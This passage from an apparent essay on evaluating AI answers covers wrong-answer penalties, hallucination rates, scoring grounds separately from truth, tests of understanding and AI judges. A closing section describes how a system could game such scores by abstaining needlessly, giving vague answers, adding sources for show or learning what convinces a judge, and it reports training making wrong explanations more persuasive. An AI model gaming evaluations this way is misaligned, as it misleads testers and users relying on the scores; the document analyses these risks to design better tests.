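If wrong answers carry no penalty, the assistant should answer even when it has only a 1% chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer at 80% but abstain at 60%, and with a penalty of 9 it should abstain at both. The assistant can only follow this rule well if it can judge its chances. If it thinks it has an 80% chance when it really has a 60% chance, it will answer when the penalty is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points each time.

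Testers can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

McKinnon and Gerken hold that speakers need better grounds when more is at stake, but neither gives numbers. The penalty for a wrong answer provides one, the number of right answers needed to make up for it. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, so a single penalty won't suit every question. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how sure a model has to be before it answers.

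### Telling the model the penalty

Testers usually apply penalties without telling the model, so it can't adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, test questions that state how errors and abstentions will be scored. For example, a question might add that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four models from 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

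When the questions said nothing about scoring, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. These are the average scores per question for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Scoring | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rubric not stated | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Penalty of 1, rubric not stated | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy, rubric stated | 0.71 | 0.73 |
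| Penalty of 1, rubric stated | 0.46 | 0.55 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The first two rows therefore imply that the check reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%. It removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions, so it raises the score for any penalty above roughly half a point. The remaining errors are mostly mistakes that the model made twice. Fu and colleagues found the same weakness on trivia questions, where models confidently repeated wrong answers.

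Under open rubrics, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The researchers used a different procedure at zero. They had told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers. The gain there, from 0.71 to 0.73, therefore does not show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

The second row of the table also shows that a penalty can favour the check even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty made models more careful even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

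Kalai and colleagues describe their experiment as stylised. They used each model's default settings and didn't aim for a fair comparison between them. They acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, so questions without a rubric are closer to real use. A model that abstains correctly when a test states the penalty may still misjudge how much a mistake would matter to a traveller who doesn't say.

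### How to read a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of 1 in its AA-Omniscience test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without documents or web searches. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The two main measures, apart from accuracy, are

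net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered).

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the best scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% on the current version, v1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

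These two figures imply that out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong, and gets the other 9 partly right or doesn't answer them. It is therefore wrong on about 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, which means that it gave a wrong answer to 57% of the questions it failed to get right. The rate could be mistaken for the share of all its answers that are wrong, which is about 12% if abstentions count as answers.

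The hallucination rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the right answers to the 9 questions it answered with "I don't know" and changed nothing else. It would get 88 right and 12 wrong, raising its net score to 76. But its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, because its only failures would be wrong answers.

A model can likewise get a low hallucination rate by knowing little and answering few questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on the current test, at 4%, but a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%. A model that never answered would score 0%. Unanswered questions can also include those a model refuses for safety reasons. Ravikumar thinks testers should count these separately, since a model may know the answer to a question it refuses.

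The net score avoids these problems but depends on the penalty for wrong answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the earlier set of questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score stayed level. That works out to about 18 more right answers and about 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions.

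With a penalty of 3, the same answers would have earned Fable 5.1 about −4 and Fable 5 about −1. The newer model would have scored lower, and both would have scored below a model that always abstained. This comparison is not quite fair, since both models might have abstained more often if told that the penalty was 3.

### When a lucky guess earns a point

All these scores depend on whether an answer is true, not on how the model arrived at it, so their verdicts on some of the ferry answers differ from those of both the knowledge norm and the justification norm. The table uses a penalty of 3.

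| Answer | Score | Proper under the knowledge norm? | Proper under the justification norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current timetable | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Changed timetable | −3 | No | Yes |
| Lucky guess | 1 | No | No |
| Wrong guess | −3 | No | No |
| Unexplained timetable | 1 | Yes | Yes |

A defender of the scores could borrow McKinnon's comparison with poker, in which a player who keeps making bad bets will lose money even if some of them win. If an assistant has a 10% chance of inventing the right departure time, each guess has an expected score of 0.1 − 3 × 0.9 = −2.6. Over many questions, such guesses lose far more points than they gain. The best strategy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above the threshold, which is close to what the justification norm requires.

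This is a good defence of the scores as an incentive, as long as the penalty suits the questions. On yes-or-no questions with a penalty of 1, random guessing scores 0 on average, the same as abstaining, so the scores don't reward a model for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. A developer also can't tell from a good average which of the right answers were lucky.

Testers can find out more if they control the model's sources. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. Each product received the same 1,000 documents and answered 1,000 questions three times. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so each product had 54 chances to answer without support.

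The researchers used a penalty of 4 points, so a product should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. They also deducted 4 points for any answer to the 18 unsupported questions, even a right one.

| Product | Accuracy | Unsupported questions answered (of 54) | Answered correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 53 | 33 | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 12 | 6 | 0.862 |
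| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 9 | 6 | 0.767 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy partly because it answered nearly every question. All three products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, but they differed much more in how often they declined.

Gemini would have scored better by declining the unsupported questions, even if its 33 right answers had earned full credit instead of a penalty. It answered 53 of these questions and got 20 wrong, so it would have scored 33 − 4 × 20 = −47 points, compared with 0 for declining. The model behind the product had probably learned some of these facts in training, and a reliabilist could accept a reliable memory as grounds, but it was right only 62% of the time, well below the 80% threshold. The researchers had also told the Gemini and OpenAI products to rely on the documents, so a user would not have expected an answer from memory.

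Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, but its product scored lowest of the three, though the gap to Gemini was not statistically significant. They discovered the 18 unsupported questions only when checking the documents. That is a small number, but enough to separate Gemini from the other two. No product's instructions mentioned the penalty. The Gemini and OpenAI products had instructions to decline when the documents had no answer, while CustomGPT.ai's did not.

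Access to documents affected the error rate far more than the choice of product did. Without documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered about 56% of the questions wrong, compared with 2% to 3% for the three products. Penalties can discourage a model from answering without grounds, but giving it better grounds lets it answer more questions correctly.

### Well-supported errors and long odds

The answer from the outdated timetable loses as many points as an invented departure time. If developers assume that every lost point came from a guess, they may train the assistant to abstain more often instead of giving it a newer timetable. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, leaving aside the 18 unsupported questions, Gemini gave 70 wrong answers and CustomGPT.ai gave 64. Nearly all of them came with retrieved documents, but those documents may not have supported the answers, since a product can retrieve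 a page that doesn't settle the question and answer anyway. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the product misread a good source or correctly read an outdated one.

A model may lose credit for a true and well-supported answer because the test itself is wrong. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

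The threshold rule also implies that a high enough probability is always sufficient for an assertion, but the lottery case casts doubt on this. Even with a penalty of 9, saying that a particular ticket in a 1,000-ticket lottery lost has an expected score of 0.999 − 9 × 0.001 = 0.99, compared with 0 for "I don't know". A penalty above 999 would make it better to abstain, but it would also rule out almost everything people say. And no penalty can permit DeRose's newspaper report while forbidding the lottery claim he compares it with, because the report is less probable.

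Anyone who thinks the lottery statement is improper must therefore reject the threshold as a complete rule for assertion. It could still be useful for most factual questions, where models rarely have to rely on odds like these. When they do, the natural answer is hedged, but a test whose only categories are right, wrong and "I don't know" has no separate score for it. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to handle hedged answers too. Testers would then have to decide how many points a hedged answer should earn when right and lose when wrong.

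## How to score grounds and understanding separately from truth

To stop giving lucky guesses full credit, testers have to judge whether the model had grounds for its answer without looking at whether the answer was right.

### One question with two hidden answers

Bronder's *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) did this with small puzzles. The model sees a table of five candidates and has to name the only one that qualifies. Suppose Ana meets every condition, and Ben meets all but one, for which the table has no value. If Ben's missing value is "no", only Ana qualifies. If it is "yes", both qualify, and the model should reply that the table establishes no single candidate. The instructions tell the model that a missing value is unknown, not "no", and where to find the value. They allow one lookup.

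Every puzzle has both versions, and the table doesn't show which one the model has. If the model names Ana without looking up Ben's value, it will be right in one version and wrong in the other, on the same evidence.

A program can therefore detect unsupported answers without the answer key. It tries each possible value in the empty field and works out the correct answer each time. If the correct answer changes, the model needed the missing value, and an answer that names a candidate without it is unsupported.

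Bronder ran 64 such puzzles on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model looked up the value in 41 of them, and in two others it said that the table established no single candidate. In the remaining 21, it named a candidate without checking.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 43 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 11 | 10 |

Of the model's 64 answers, 54 (84%) were correct, but only 43 (67%) had support. In one of Bronder's logs, the model wrote that the missing value could change the answer, then treated that value as a "no" because it couldn't confirm a "yes".

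Bronder's program then supplied the missing value in the 21 unsupported cases. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones. In a larger run, 33 of 512 responses were unsupported. Bronder replayed each of the 33 from the point where the model had answered, with each of three lookup results that differed by a single character. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the result ruled them out and kept all 33 when the result confirmed them. It also kept all 33 when the result contained no information, so an extra turn to think did not by itself change its answers.

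No supported answer was wrong, because the lookup always returned the true value. The experiment therefore has no case like the changed timetable. Testers could add one by having the lookup sometimes return an outdated value.

The puzzles are also artificial, and Bronder tested only two models. The other, Gemma 4, made the lookup in all 512 of its responses and never gave an unsupported answer. Bronder didn't test Gemma on complete tables, where a lookup would be unnecessary, so this could be good judgement or just a habit of looking everything up. Qwen's failures were partly random. Of the 31 prompts that led to an unsupported answer, 29 did so on only one of two attempts.

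### Evidence for the right claim at the right time

Outside such puzzles, nobody can list every fact that might be missing. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a formal account of when someone may rely on an AI system's message, and this account shows what a tester would have to check instead. In the paper's main example, an AI agent helping Oma renew her passport checks her draft application and records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still in the agent's context and still true of the old draft, but it is no longer a good reason to submit the new one.

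Alglave and Cousot count a claim as reliable only if it meets five conditions:

1. The system's message actually asserts the claim.
2. Accepted knowledge of the subject, such as the current passport rules, justifies the claim and does not justify its negation.
3. The system's sources justify the information that the message stands for, and not its negation.
4. That information supports this particular claim.
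5. The material in the system's context justifies the message, and not its negation.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the app stores the same thumbnail for a clear scan and a blurred scan of Oma's old passport. The thumbnail might support the claim that the clear scan is usable, but not that the blurred one is. To act on a reliable claim, the system also needs up-to-date evidence and the authority to do what it proposes.

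This account gives each kind of failure its own label, so a developer could distinguish an assistant whose source was wrong from one that drew the wrong conclusion from a good source. Scoring answers only as right or wrong can't show that difference.

The second condition makes the account stricter than the justification norm. If the accepted knowledge includes the fact that the ferry was moved to 22:10, the answer "22:40" is unreliable even though the assistant could not have known about the change. A tester who wants to score grounds separately from truth should therefore drop that condition and judge the answer only by the information available to the assistant.

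The account also depends on people to decide what each message asserts, which knowledge to accept and which sources support which claims. These are the questions judges are most likely to disagree on, and the formal definitions do not answer them.

### Whether a stated justification helps the reader

Users rarely have the means to check all this, and often have only the model's own explanation to go on. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether such explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a reader could judge it correctly without the explanation. They then measured how often readers judged correctly *with* the explanation in each group, and averaged the four results:

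score = (right, easy + right, hard + wrong, easy + wrong, hard) / 4.

Here, "easy" means that the reader judged correctly from the answer alone. Weighting right and wrong answers equally matters because most answers from a good model are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who believes everything will judge 90% of its answers correctly. With equal weights, that reader scores only 0.5, the average of 1 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones.

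In a study with 19 students, the explanations didn't help the students judge answers to competition maths problems. They judged correctly 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the explanation. Each student judged eight answers each way, so the gap is about four judgements out of 152, too few to conclude that the explanations did harm.

For larger comparisons, the researchers used language models as the readers. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to give explanations that were less useful for catching mistakes. Training may be part of the reason. The researchers followed one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training on school maths problems. Before developers trained it on which answers people prefer, its explanations let readers catch 72% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, compared with 60%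 afterwards. The training probably made the explanations for wrong answers more convincing.

Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style or adding hedges where the model was least confident had no consistent effect, but adding new information helped. In maths, it helped to compare an explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, the researchers had a stronger model check each statement, which raised the score for another small model, Llama3.1-8B, from 0.625 to 0.711 on one set of questions.

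A scorecard therefore shouldn't give credit for support just because an answer comes with a good explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people read a model's explanation of one answer and predicted its answer to a related question. The explanation helped most when it stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question, and it could mislead people when it was persuasive but irrelevant. Testers can make better use of explanations by similarly checking whether the model applies its stated reason to the next case.

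### Defining, applying and varying a concept

Understanding, as Hills and others describe it, includes the ability to handle new cases, so testers can't measure it with a single question. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers called this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages that were supposedly only façades.

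They explain first why exams work for people. Human misunderstandings tend to be few and systematic. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example or statement 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

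any human interpretation f that agrees with f\* on all of S is equal to f\*.

A person who answers all of S correctly must then understand the concept. But the definition covers only human interpretations. A model might agree with f\* on all of S and still differ from it elsewhere, and in that case passing the exam doesn't show that the model understands.

The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The next table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

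| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rate in the first row is twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that random guessing would score 1. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this inflates the numbers. The unscaled figure of 28% is easier to interpret, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the researchers had not doubled.

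The post's other objections are more serious. Students often memorise definitions they can't use, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people. The researchers also didn't give people the same tasks, so we can't tell how much larger the gap between defining and using a concept is for models. The results still show that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

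One correct application isn't enough either. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,600 puzzles, each with a hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another. For each puzzle, a model saw three examples and then had to apply the rule to ten new grids. The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right on average. But every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

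If a model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time (0.63^10). The actual figure is higher, which suggests that models apply some rules reliably and others erratically. A tester who asked for only one grid per puzzle could not tell which rules a model applies reliably.

A model can also get a grid right for the wrong reason. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which models solved similar puzzles and stated the rule in words. The researchers scored the grids and rules separately, and people graded the rules.

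Failing a follow-up question doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), models answering questions about stories were 21 to 72 percentage points better at recognising what a character knew than at using this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. Extra help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from results like these that models' understanding in use is "real but uneven".

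Some tests avoid needing an answer key by having a model judge its own work. In one such test, the model writes an example of a concept and later has to say whether the example fits. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, did this with 491 concepts and ten models, most newer than those in the potemkin study. They also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes. A model can agree with itself because it holds the same wrong idea both times, or because it approves whatever it is shown.

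This result holds across models, but a given model was not more prone to mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their 12 tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasons and then judges it. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as understanding.

A model that correctly answers a varied set of new questions has shown that it can explain and apply a concept across the kinds of cases tested, but its original answer may still have lacked grounds. For example, an assistant could understand how holidays affect ferry timetables and still invent tonight's departure time. Correct answers also wouldn't persuade DuVall, who denies that language models understand anything.

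### A scorecard for two systems

Suppose testers give two assistants the same 100 questions and judge every answer for both truth and support. The numbers are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 60 | 62 |
| Supported but false | 5 | 8 |
| Unsupported but true | 10 | 3 |
| Unsupported and false | 15 | 2 |
| Abstained | 10 | 25 |

System A is more accurate, with 70 right answers to B's 65. But only 65 of A's 90 claims had support (72%), compared with 70 of B's 75 (93%). B has more answers that are both supported and true, so A's lead in accuracy comes entirely from lucky guesses.

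The same numbers show how often each system broke each norm. "Supported and true" is only a rough stand-in for knowledge, because it includes answers that are well supported but right only by luck, such as one taken from last winter's timetable that happens to still be correct. It might also include a true claim, based only on the odds, that a lottery ticket lost.

| Rule | Answers that break it | System A | System B |
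|---|---|---|---|
| Assert only what is true | All false answers | 20 | 10 |
| Assert only what you have good grounds for | All unsupported answers | 25 | 5 |
| Assert only what you know | All except supported true answers | 30 | 13 |

B does better under every norm, but by different margins. A breaks the truth norm twice as often as B and the justification norm five times as often. For other systems, the choice of norm could change the ranking. Suppose B's eight supported false answers had instead been unsupported but true. B would then break the truth norm 2 times instead of 10 and the justification norm 13 times instead of 5, but it would still break the knowledge norm 13 times.

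The scores also suggest different fixes for the two systems. A's main problem is answering without grounds. If it had abstained on the 25 questions where it did this, it would have given 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones. B rarely answers without grounds, but 8 of its 70 supported answers were false (11%), compared with 5 of A's 65 (8%). B's developers should look for outdated or unreliable sources before they train it to abstain more.

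Now suppose the testers ask several follow-up questions about each answer. For a departure time, they might ask why Sundays are different and what would happen on a holiday Monday. A passes on 45 answers and B on 31. A scores higher on understanding, both in total and as a share of its claims (50% to 41%). B may be good at looking things up but poor at explaining them. A student who wants to learn how something works might prefer A, while a traveller who needs one departure time should prefer B.

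### Who judges support

Bronder's program could judge support because the puzzles had a few fixed rules. For ordinary questions, the judge will usually be an expert or another AI model, and neither should be shown the correct answer. In Turri's experiments, people were much less willing to say that Maria's inventory justified her claim when they knew the claim was false. Judges who can see the answer key might likewise mark down good evidence that happened to mislead, and the support score would then partly measure truth.

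The answer key can also be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 56 problems from a research-level physics test and found errors in 21 of them. Such an error can put a true, well-supported answer in the scorecard's row for supported falsehoods. If that row has many answers, the testers should check the key as well as the system's sources.

Experts are expensive, so testers will want to use AI judges. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) found that models can often judge criticisms of an answer even when they can't answer the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, got only 16% of the questions right, but it agreed with a much stronger model's verdict on 95% of the criticisms. However, the stronger model could be wrong, and high agreement is easy to reach if most of the criticisms deserve the same verdict.

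Other results are less encouraging. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem in which Jones sells 14 items at a price the text never gives. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total. When the question said "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42 without comment. That answer is reasonable if the user is only supposing a price, but on other questions, models sometimes claimed that the source passage contained a figure that the question had invented. An AI judge with the same weakness might accept any claim that comes with a suitable premise, so it needs the original source and an instruction to find the supporting words in it.

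A judge who sees only the final answer can also miss evidence against it. *RPCBench* (2026) examined 31,172 responses to recommendation requests that rested on mistaken assumptions. In 6,625 of them, the model's written reasoning identified a mistaken assumption but its answer didn't mention it. These were 27% of the responses whose reasoning had identified one. For an evidentialist, everything the model had identified bears on whether its answer was justified, so judges should see the reasoning where it is available.

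### How a system could game the scores

A system that declined all 100 questions would show no breaches of any norm of assertion in the table above. Testers therefore need to know how many of B's 25 abstentions were necessary. If B had a current timetable for 15 of those questions, it could properly have answered them. Declining them would break none of the norms, but a traveller would still consider it a fault.

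A system could also make its claims safer but less useful by making them vaguer. For example, "The last ferry leaves some time this evening" has excellent support. To discourage this, testers can specify how precise an answer has to be and count anything vaguer as an abstention.

Developers might also train a system to add sources to answers it would have given anyway. Testers can detect this by changing the source, as in the test with the ferry timetable. They should also mix in questions that need no lookup. Otherwise, a system could score well by looking up everything, which takes extra time and money.

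Follow-up questions lose their value once models have trained on them. For each puzzle, Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that can produce many new grids for the same rule, so testers can keep asking fresh questions. This is much harder in medicine or law, where somebody has to write new cases and check the answers.

The judge may be the weakest point. If developers train a system to earn high marks from a particular judge, the system may learn what convinces that judge instead of what counts as support. Zhu and colleagues found that Tulu's wrong answers became harder to catch after training on people's preferences, which suggests that the danger is real. Testers could keep some judges secret from developers and have experts recheck a random sample of the marks.

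### One total or several scores

A single total would make it easier for a hospital or a ferry company to choose one assistant. If testers publish only separate scores, each developer can advertise whichever score its system leads on. Publishing the formula for the total would at least show how much weight the testers give each quality.

But small changes to the formula can reverse the result. Suppose a system earns a point for each true answer, each supported answer and each answer on which it passes the follow-up questions. A gets 70 + 65 + 45 = 180 points, and B gets 65 + 70 + 31 = 166. If each system also loses a point for every unsupported claim, A falls to 155 and B only to 161, so B wins. Neither formula is obviously unreasonable, and the test results don't determine which is better.

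A total also lets a system offset a fault with an unrelated strength. Under the first formula, A's good explanations outweigh its 25 unsupported claims, which makes little sense to someone who missed a ferry because of one of those claims. On Lackey's or Williamson's view, too, a speaker can't make an improper assertion proper by explaining something else well.

Buyers could instead set a limit on the fault they care about most and compare only the systems that stay within it. If a ferry company accepted at most 10% unsupported claims, B (7%) would qualify and A (28%) would not. The company would still have to defend its choice of 10%, but customers could see the limit and object to it. A tutoring service might also set a minimum for understanding, and might then find that neither system qualified.
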